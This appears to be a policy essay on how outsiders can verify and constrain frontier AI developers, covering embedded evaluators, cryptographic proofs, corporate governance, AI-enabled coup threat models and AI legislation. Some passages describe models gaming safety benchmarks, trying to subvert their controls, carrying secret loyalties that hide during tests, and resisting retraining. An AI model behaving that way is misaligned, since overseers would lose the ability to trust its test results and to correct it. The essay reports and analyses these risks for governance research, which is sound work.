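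Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings without an Anthropic veto, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in predefined categories of sensitive material, and Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some safety information would help malicious users or competitors, so instead of publishing it, the company lets evaluators see it and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions".

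This kind of redaction right could defeat the purpose of outside review, because a company could keep a reassuring conclusion and remove the evidence that would let readers question it. As a safeguard, METR may disclose whether Anthropic removed anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was removed, though readers still can't see the missing evidence.

The scope of the redaction right is not entirely clear. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" for that assessment, which sounds broader than a fixed list of categories. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR used its right to disclose this.

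Good access does not guarantee a good evaluation. EconoTimes also reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said reviewers need expertise in the particular systems they assess, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. She added that testing only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

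### OpenAI's version

Sam Altman similarly promised outside researchers "employee level" access to OpenAI on 12 September 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

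Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models and a selection of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. They can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides. OpenAI may also request the removal of any non-public information from the report. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it couldn't tell the public whether OpenAI had tested such a model properly before OpenAI's staff used it.

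The terms also include some real protections. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish which access requests the company refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee directly.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them, from training to internal use. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes further terms in a critical review of the programme, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm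 something. The restriction protects OpenAI from an employee's mistakes but makes it harder for Apollo to report a problem that staff know about and the records do not show.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but argues that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. This seems right, because OpenAI has opened particular questions to outsiders for limited periods, while Anthropic has given METR's team general access like that of its own risk staff. OpenAI may still fulfil the pledge, and Transluce expects a second assessment with broader access in early 2027.

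### Whether there is anything to verify

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, doubts that verification is the right goal for now. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove. Researchers also lack settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety benchmark only because it learned during training how to do well on that benchmark.

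This is a serious problem for the whole approach. In the earlier calculation, three passes on tests that an outsider chose were strong evidence because unsafe models failed half the time. If unsafe models passed with probability 0.9, the same three passes would raise the chance that the model is safe from 50% to only 54%. Having an outsider choose the tests helps little when safe and unsafe models pass them at similar rates.

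Cotra would prefer outside investigators to work like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about what could go wrong and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, and outside researchers could judge the evaluators as well as the developers. Broad redaction rights make this difficult. If a company may remove the evidence behind a conclusion, the public has to trust the evaluator's judgement instead of the company's, though the evaluator has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

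Her objection is weaker for claims about procedure. Outsiders can already use logs and interviews to check whether a company ran a test before a certain date, even while scientists disagree about what the test measures.

### What cryptography and secure hardware can prove

Outsiders can check some claims without seeing the secrets behind them. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies such proofs to language models. The developer publishes the model's design, a set of test material, a claimed numerical result and a commitment to the weights, which is a short string computed from them. The string does not reveal the weights, but the developer cannot later substitute different ones without detection. The proof then shows that the committed weights give the claimed result, so the auditor doesn't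 have to repeat the computation.

A system called FlashProve does something similar for individual responses. A company could pass an audit with one model and then quietly give its customers a cheaper one. With FlashProve, each response can come with a proof that the committed model produced it, without revealing the model's weights. If the auditor tested the model with the same commitment, customers know they are getting the model that passed.

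It is hard to keep a model's weights secret in these proofs. *Sable* (2026) presents a rival system whose proofs reveal some intermediate values of the computation, and it reports that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model. A popular service answers that many requests quickly, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve avoids the leak, its proofs are 6 to 27 times smaller, and a computer has checked the mathematics of its protocol. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) extends the method to commercial products. Its proofs also cover the hidden instructions that a company adds to a user's request, the tools the model calls and conversations with many turns, so they could expose some of the unannounced changes that make an audit out of date.

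Secure hardware could also let an evaluator run secret tests on a secret model without either side seeing what belongs to the other. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot look into. The chip uses a key built in by the manufacturer to sign a statement of which program is running there, and outsiders can check the signature. Brundage and colleagues report that the non-profit OpenMined has tested software for secure evaluation with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using enclaves in Nvidia's H100 chips. This approach relies on the manufacturer and on nobody having tampered with the chip, so AAL-4 includes taking some chips apart.

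These techniques are better at proving that something happened than at ruling out that something else did. A developer could publish a proof on 2 March that its committed model had completed a particular test. The proof would establish that the test had taken place by then, but employees might have been using the model since February on machines that produce no proofs. To rule this out, an auditor would have to account for nearly all the computing power the company controls, which nobody can yet do reliably.

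A proof also does not show that a decision was wise. It might establish beyond doubt that a model answered 30% of a set of questions about biological weapons correctly, but people would still have to judge whether those were the right questions and whether 30% was low enough to let anyone use the model.

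## The view that developers must be bound by rules they cannot easily change

Even a thorough audit describes a company only as it is now. Its executives may later leave, run short of money or persuade themselves that an emergency justifies an exception to its rules. People who want binding rules therefore think a developer should give up some freedom while its intentions are still good. They want it to divide power among people who can say no to one another, and to make its most important promises hard for any of them to revoke.

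### Why giving up power can help a borrower

Economists call a promise a credible commitment if others can believe it because whoever made it either cannot break it or would lose too much by breaking it. Their standard historical example is English government debt. Seventeenth-century kings borrowed heavily and repaid when it suited them, so lenders charged them higher interest to cover the risk. In 1672 Charles II stopped most payments to the bankers who had lent to him.

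Suppose lenders want to earn 5% on average and think there is a one-in-ten chance that the king will repay nothing after a year. They must charge 16.7% interest, since 0.9 × 1.167 is 1.05. If the chance of default falls to one in a hundred, they need to charge only 6.1%. An honest king therefore pays much more interest because he has the power to default, even if he never uses it, and would gain by giving that power up.

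In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the revolution of 1688 took this power away. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, Parliament examined how the Crown spent the money, and kings later lost the right to dismiss judges at will. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term government loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

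Other scholars doubt that the revolution deserves so much credit. Gregory Clark (1996) found no break around 1688 in the returns on land and similar private assets, which suggests that property was already fairly secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that government borrowing stayed expensive for decades afterwards and that its cost moved mainly with wars. David Stasavage (2003) argued that lenders' confidence depended on which party controlled Parliament, because lenders had closer ties to the Whigs than to the Tories.

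These findings weaken the claim that new rules quickly produce trust, but the reasoning in the loan example still holds. The most important point for AI developers is Stasavage's, that a veto protects outsiders only while the people who hold it share the outsiders' interests.

### AI-enabled coups

The most alarming argument for dividing power is that a developer's leaders might use its models to take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) made it in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse or expose the plot. AI systems that could do the helpers' work would remove this check.

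The report describes three routes. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. A developer could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests but later serves whoever it is loyal to. Such a model might pass the loyalty on to successors it helps build, including systems that a government buys for its army. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan strategy, attack computer networks or design weapons faster than anyone else could respond.

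If a plot needs 100 people and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one will is over 99%. A hundred copies of one model might all decide the same way, in which case the chance would be only 5%.

Nobody has carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on AI systems being able to replace soldiers as well as programmers. A software company has no army, so its leaders would probably need a government's help or access to military systems. The report therefore covers the risk from heads of state and generals as well as executives. But someone at a developer could train a disloyal model long before using it, so the constraints would have to be in place before training begins.

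### Four tests, and three companies

It helps to judge any constraint by asking who can trigger it, who can amend it, who would see a breach, and who could enforce it against a company that refused to comply. On North and Weingast's account, England had reasonable answers to all four questions after 1688. Parliament could withhold taxes, the king could not change the rules alone, Parliament could inspect his spending, and he knew he could be deposed, as his predecessor had been.

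Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed in October before selling shares to the public. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The filing also describes a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust therefore elects four of the seven directors and the founders can decide the other three.

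OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, but a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The Foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove every director (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). OpenAI accepted these terms in October 2025 in a settlement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states.

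Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company with no public mission in its charter. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of its votes.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger it? | The trust, by replacing directors | The Foundation, by replacing directors, and its safety committee, by halting a release | Internal safety councils, executives and Alphabet's board |
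| Who can amend it? | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust | The Foundation's board, with notice to the attorneys general of significant changes | Google's management, for its safety policy |
| Who would see a breach? | Directors, and trustees when directors or managers inform them | The safety committee, and the attorneys general if they ask | Mostly insiders |
| Who could enforce it? | The trust, or shareholders in court | The Foundation or the attorneys general | Shareholders, mainly over financial losses |

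### Anthropic's trust and its founders

The trust's power over Anthropic is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. To block a model they thought too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. Even the board's role is uncertain. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule that executives must defer to the board on such a decision.

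An empty seat can also deprive the trust of its majority. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October. That left its directors with three of the six filled seats, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. The same charter required the company to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Such notice is valuable because directors can act before the transfer happens.

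Critics have worried most about how the rules can be amended. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust under terms Anthropic had not published. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic has since filed the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus, which makes the terms easier to examine. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

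That is a real hurdle, since the founders cannot clear it alone and employees may care a great deal about safety. But employees also depend on the company for their pay. They vote through a special class of stock, which, Rijo notes, they lose if they join a rival, so an employee who left for a competitor in protest would also lose the vote.

The political theorist Jon Elster once compared adopting a constitution to Ulysses having his sailors tie him to the mast so he could not steer towards the Sirens. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he revised the comparison, because people who write constitutions often want to bind others. The founders' special share fits this later account because it protects them from investors who might put profit first but does not restrain the founders themselves.

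The share has limits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most founders cannot agree, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the number of founders in the company that holds it has been below three for 90 days. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. This weakens their financial motive to take risks but also reduces what they would lose if a risk went badly.

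The trustees are better protected from pressure. Anthropic's (2026) announcement of Ben Bernanke's appointment to the trust says that they hold no equity in the company, and Zinner reports that they choose one another for renewable one-year terms. But independence does not guarantee expertise. Bernanke used to head the US central bank, and the other trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its members could probably recognise a conflict of interest, but might need help to judge whether a model's safety tests were adequate.

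KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from the stock exchange's rule requiring an independent nominating committee. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee, which Zinner says receives advance notice of new trustees. She cannot veto them in that role, but the arrangement gives management an early chance to object.

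Outsiders can do little if the whole system fails. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance competing interests only if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts usually defer to informed directors with no personal interest in the decision. Members of the public cannot sue on this ground, even though the public benefit is supposed to be theirs. Anthropic (2026) publishes an annual *Public Benefit Report* with commentary from the trust, but the report is the company's assessment of itself.

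### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI is subject to a more direct check. Stokel-Walker reports that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On safety and security questions, the settlement also requires the business's directors to consider only the mission, whereas Anthropic's directors must balance their company's mission against shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general, whom OpenAI's executives did not choose, can investigate and go to court if the Foundation neglects its duties.

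The Foundation's control over the business is weakened because many of its directors also sit on the business's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has reduced the overlap a little. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, may attend the business's board meetings but cannot vote. The attorneys general are more independent, but they cannot easily detect a technical breach unless someone tells them.

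Google DeepMind has the weakest formal constraints of the three. Google created its safety councils and can overrule or abolish them, however conscientious they may be. Alphabet's large existing business gives it a strong reason to avoid a scandal, but people who want binding rules consider this kind of reputational restraint too weak when the potential gain is very large.

### Constraints inside the company

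Boards usually act over weeks or months, while employees start training runs and change a model's permissions every day. A developer can therefore also create a separate safety authority, a person or team that can stop such work without first persuading the people who want to continue. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement to a rocket launch, where a single "no-go" stops the countdown, and to Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to halt the factory and nobody may punish them for it.

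People who hold this view would accept a company's account of its power to stop only if it included a named person, a date and a number that others could measure. They want evidence that someone has used the power or tested it under independent observation. Until then, they regard it as "a claim, not a fact". They think the person who challenges a decision must do so before the company makes it, and that this person's pay or promotion must not depend on the decision going ahead. At OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on a release.

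Some steps are dangerous enough that several people should have to approve them, as with launching nuclear weapons. In an AI company, these might include copying a model's weights, switching off monitoring or training a model on secret instructions. Suppose three people must approve a step, and each has a 20% chance of going along with an improper order. If they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is 0.8%. If one executive appoints all three and can dismiss them, they may tend to make the same decision, and the chance could be close to 20%.

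Extra approvals also delay good decisions. If each of the three approvers independently refuses one proper request in ten, together they will block 27% of proper requests. So a company should save the rule for rare steps that would be hard to reverse.

### Constraints in the model itself

A developer can also train its models to refuse certain requests. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a published document that it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, one of which forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and it requires Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, rules out using its models to undermine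 human autonomy or people's participation in civic life.

If this training works, AI systems would resist plots in some of the ways human helpers used to, so a plotter could not succeed simply by giving them orders. Publishing the text also helps, because outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with it and ask the company why it changed a passage.

But legitimacy is hard for Claude to judge from inside a conversation. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. Someone plotting to gain power unfairly could lie about all of this, or divide the work into tasks that each look harmless. A good constitution also doesn't prove that a model has no secret loyalty. To check for one, auditors would have to examine the model and how the company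 trained it.

The company can also retrain the model or build another one without the rule. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A model that fought retraining to protect its principles would pose a different danger, since those principles might be wrong. Anthropic's constitution therefore forbids Claude to undermine the company's ability to correct it. Microsoft's draft code for its models similarly forbids them to resist correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this the right rule for the machine, but point out that it does not settle who holds the power to correct or shut down a model and who decides to use it.

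A model's refusal therefore cannot stop a determined developer by itself, but it can force the developer to do something more noticeable. An executive whose model refuses an order has to find engineers and computing power to train a more obedient one. The refusal causes only a delay if the executive can order this alone. But if retraining requires three people's approval and leaves a record that auditors can read, the executive again depends on people who might expose the plan.

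### The danger of locking in mistakes

A rule that is hard to change is also hard to correct. Under the first constitution of the United States, Congress needed the agreement of all thirteen states to tax imports, so in 1782 Rhode Island's refusal defeated a tax meant to help repay the debts of the Revolutionary War. Unlike the Stuart kings, Congress could not pay its lenders because every state held a veto.

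AI developers could easily make a similar mistake because the science changes fast. A company that permanently bound itself to one safety test in 2022 might now have to keep using it even though models have learned to pass it. Entrenchment also protects bad officials. If the wrong people gained control of a body like Anthropic's trust, the provisions that protect good trustees from pressure would protect them too.

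Supporters of binding rules can reply that a company should make it hard to change who decides and how, but leave the technical details open. Its charter could require an independent committee to approve every safety test, without specifying what the tests are. The charter could also let executives tighten a safeguard immediately but require public notice, a delay and outside consent before they loosen one. Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest starting small. They examined fifty older mechanisms of control and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others.

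This deals well with outdated tests. It works less well in an emergency, when loosening a safeguard might be safer, for instance to let defenders use a model against an ongoing cyberattack. An exception for emergencies would help, but executives under pressure tend to declare emergencies too readily, so someone else would have to make that decision.

If the procedure is hard to change, it also matters more who chooses the people in charge of it. Frazier called the selection of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The company's founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees now choose their own successors. People outside the company who would suffer from a bad decision have no vote in that choice.

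## The view that only public authority can make this power legitimate

Supporters of public authority think the main problem is that the people who would suffer from a developer's mistakes never got to vote on the risk, even if the developer tests its models thoroughly, lets auditors in and restricts what its executives can do. When Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the industry slow down, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* who should set the pace and whether the industry should police itself. Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning it.

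### Why good intentions do not give a right to decide

The philosopher Seth Lazar develops one version of the argument in essays on what he calls automatic authorities, computer systems that some people use to exercise power over others. He thinks that people with such power must justify what they use it for, how they use it, and why they should be the ones to hold it. A good answer to one of these questions does not make up for a bad answer to another. If a stranger broke into your house and carefully repaired the wiring, you could be glad of the repair and still question his right to be there.

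Lazar writes mostly about systems such as search engines and social media, which shape what people see. A frontier developer also has the power to expose people to danger. Suppose a developer correctly concludes that its new model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disastrous cyberattack and that the benefits outweigh the risk, so it releases the model. Its aim is good and its process was careful. But hospitals that have never heard of the model now face the extra risk, and nobody authorised the developer to accept it on their behalf.

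One reply is that only results matter. The philosopher Richard Arneson has argued that nobody, including a majority of voters, has a right to rule except as a means to good outcomes. On this view, it is hard to see why Congress should set a limit if a developer's engineers would set a wiser one. But somebody has to judge which limit is wiser, and a developer profits from a lax one. Even Arneson's test would favour giving the decision to someone else unless the developer's expertise outweighed its bias.

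Another reply appeals to the market, since people who dislike a product need not buy it. That is a good reason not to hold a vote on the price of a chatbot, but it does not help the hospital, which is exposed to the attack whether or not it is a customer. Defenders of the market can answer that everyone imposes risks on strangers without asking, as drivers do. This is true, and requiring each person's consent would forbid driving. But drivers do not set their own speed limits, and the democratic view requires only that a body answerable to the public set the limit on risk. The case for this gets stronger as the risk gets larger.

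Developers now largely concede the principle. In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI accepts that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must determine the rules. Khan (2026) reviews the blueprint clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and adds that legislators who merely ratify a company's proposal would not meet that standard, and that they need enough expertise to write their own policy.

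### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report on each new model's capabilities and intended uses when they release it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

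The duty to follow the framework is the most important change, because it makes some broken promises illegal. But the company still writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement did not apply to this model. To enforce a framework that a company wrote, a state has to work out what the company meant.

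New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments it closely resembles California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and it requires the developer to evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it must define in advance which risks they would accept, usually bring in outside evaluators, and send the AI Office a report on each model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and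 Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act. The European Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or remove it from the European market.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with the new oversight office | European Commission, through its AI Office |
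| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement so far | No publicly known fine | Not yet in force | No publicly known fine |

For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is about an hour's revenue in California and $300 million in Europe. California's fine adds little to what such a company would lose by breaking a promise. The state's law probably works mainly by exposing violations, to which customers and employees may then react.

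### Outside evaluators with a government licence

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Republican congressman Jay Obernolte with Democrat Lori Trahan and others. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the lightest duties would apply to anyone who trains a model above the same threshold as California's. Companies with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would also have to publish a framework, follow it and be audited every year. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce.

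Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an auditor would check whether a company followed its own framework, which might be poor. A verifier would judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are good enough, and could see unredacted records at any time. Because the company picks its verifier, it has a reason to look for a lenient one. To counter this, the bill would take away a verifier's licence if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Verifiers would therefore have a selfish reason to report problems in writing.

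The bill's definition of "good enough" is more permissive than it sounds. Under it, a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable if the expected benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of each. Suppose we value each life at $10 million, a little less than US agencies typically do. A 1% chance of killing a million people then counts as an expected loss of $100 billion, so a model with $150 billion in expected benefits could pass, even if the benefits went to its customers and the deaths were among other people. The Under Secretary might set stricter minimum requirements. On the democratic view, Congress has the authority to choose such a test, but many voters would be surprised to learn that Congress had chosen it.

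Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed tests, a clear division of responsibility and an obligation to fix the problems testers find. Without that obligation, a developer can learn that a safeguard fails and release the model anyway.

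The FRONTIER Act partly meets her point. Verifiers would need a procedure for prescribing corrective action. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when that action is mandatory, so the strength of the duty is not yet known. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Defying such an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

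The bill would also stop states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says that one national standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan put a time limit on preemption. Khan worries that under OpenAI's similar plan, Congress could preempt state laws before the federal testing methods exist, leaving a period when neither system works.

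A smaller flaw is that the Under Secretary could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

### Industry bodies and the power to block a release

A self-regulatory organisation would give the industry more of the work of regulation. In American finance, most brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA, a private body that writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026, and Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body by September.

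Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), wants Congress to authorise such an organisation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, he proposes that the organisation certify and fund evaluators, respond to incidents and enforce standards. He points out that AI companies have often paid their reviewers for other work and hired away their staff with better pay. He thinks the companies should instead finance an independent grant-maker that supports the evaluators.

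An industry body could offer competitive salaries and change its rules faster than a legislature could. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI body might have only five or six that mattered, each supplying a large share of its money and expertise. That would put it at high risk of capture, where an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Khan argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently. Having many members doesn't guarantee effective oversight either. FINRA and its predecessor supervised Bernard Madoff's brokerage for decades, and he had served on the predecessor's board. FINRA said in its defence that he ran his fraud through an advisory business outside its jurisdiction.

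In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes modelling AI law on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. Outside testers would examine every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The government could then block or reverse a model's release. It could do the testing itself or authorise private organisations to do it, an approach Amodei calls "regulatory markets". He would limit the government's power to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

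OpenAI's blueprint is weaker than an FAA-style law. A federal centre would have to evaluate each model before release but could not stop the release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The FRONTIER Act falls between the two, since the government could stop a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The designs therefore differ most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is with AI. Under an FAA-style law the developer must wait until it has met the standard, while under the FRONTIER Act it can proceed unless the government finds such a risk.

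In November Amodei set out five principles that he thinks any federal law should include: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. The last two principles go well beyond the FRONTIER Act, because they would limit how fast developers advance as well as what they release. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, and a speed limit would depend on such a measure.

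Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both positions. He calls liability a vital tool but thinks it is not enough on its own.

Congress has passed none of these proposals. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes another bill, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. A further bipartisan plan followed on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy,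 Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Whether the overseers deserve trust

Moving a decision to a government helps only if the government is competent and honest, and recent American practice gives some reason for doubt. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a process for reviewing frontier models before release. Forlini (2026) reported on 4 August, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the White House would show the result only to selected companies. Developers can choose whether to take part, and the government gets up to 30 days with a model before its release.

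Some details leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers "state-of-the-art" closed models that present national security risks, but that a person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined. The June order let the director of the NSA decide which models qualify and allowed the benchmarks for that decision to be classified. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

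People with very different politics objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, complained of a "de facto licensing regime". Trahan argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency that the public can see and question. The government could reasonably keep test questions secret, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass, but it could still publish who is covered, who decides and what happens to a model that fails.

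The administration also acted without any published process. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that late on a Friday afternoon in June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. Forlini writes that this effectively took the models off the market, and that the government then worked with Anthropic on their security before they became available again. Outsiders had no way to tell whether the order was wise.

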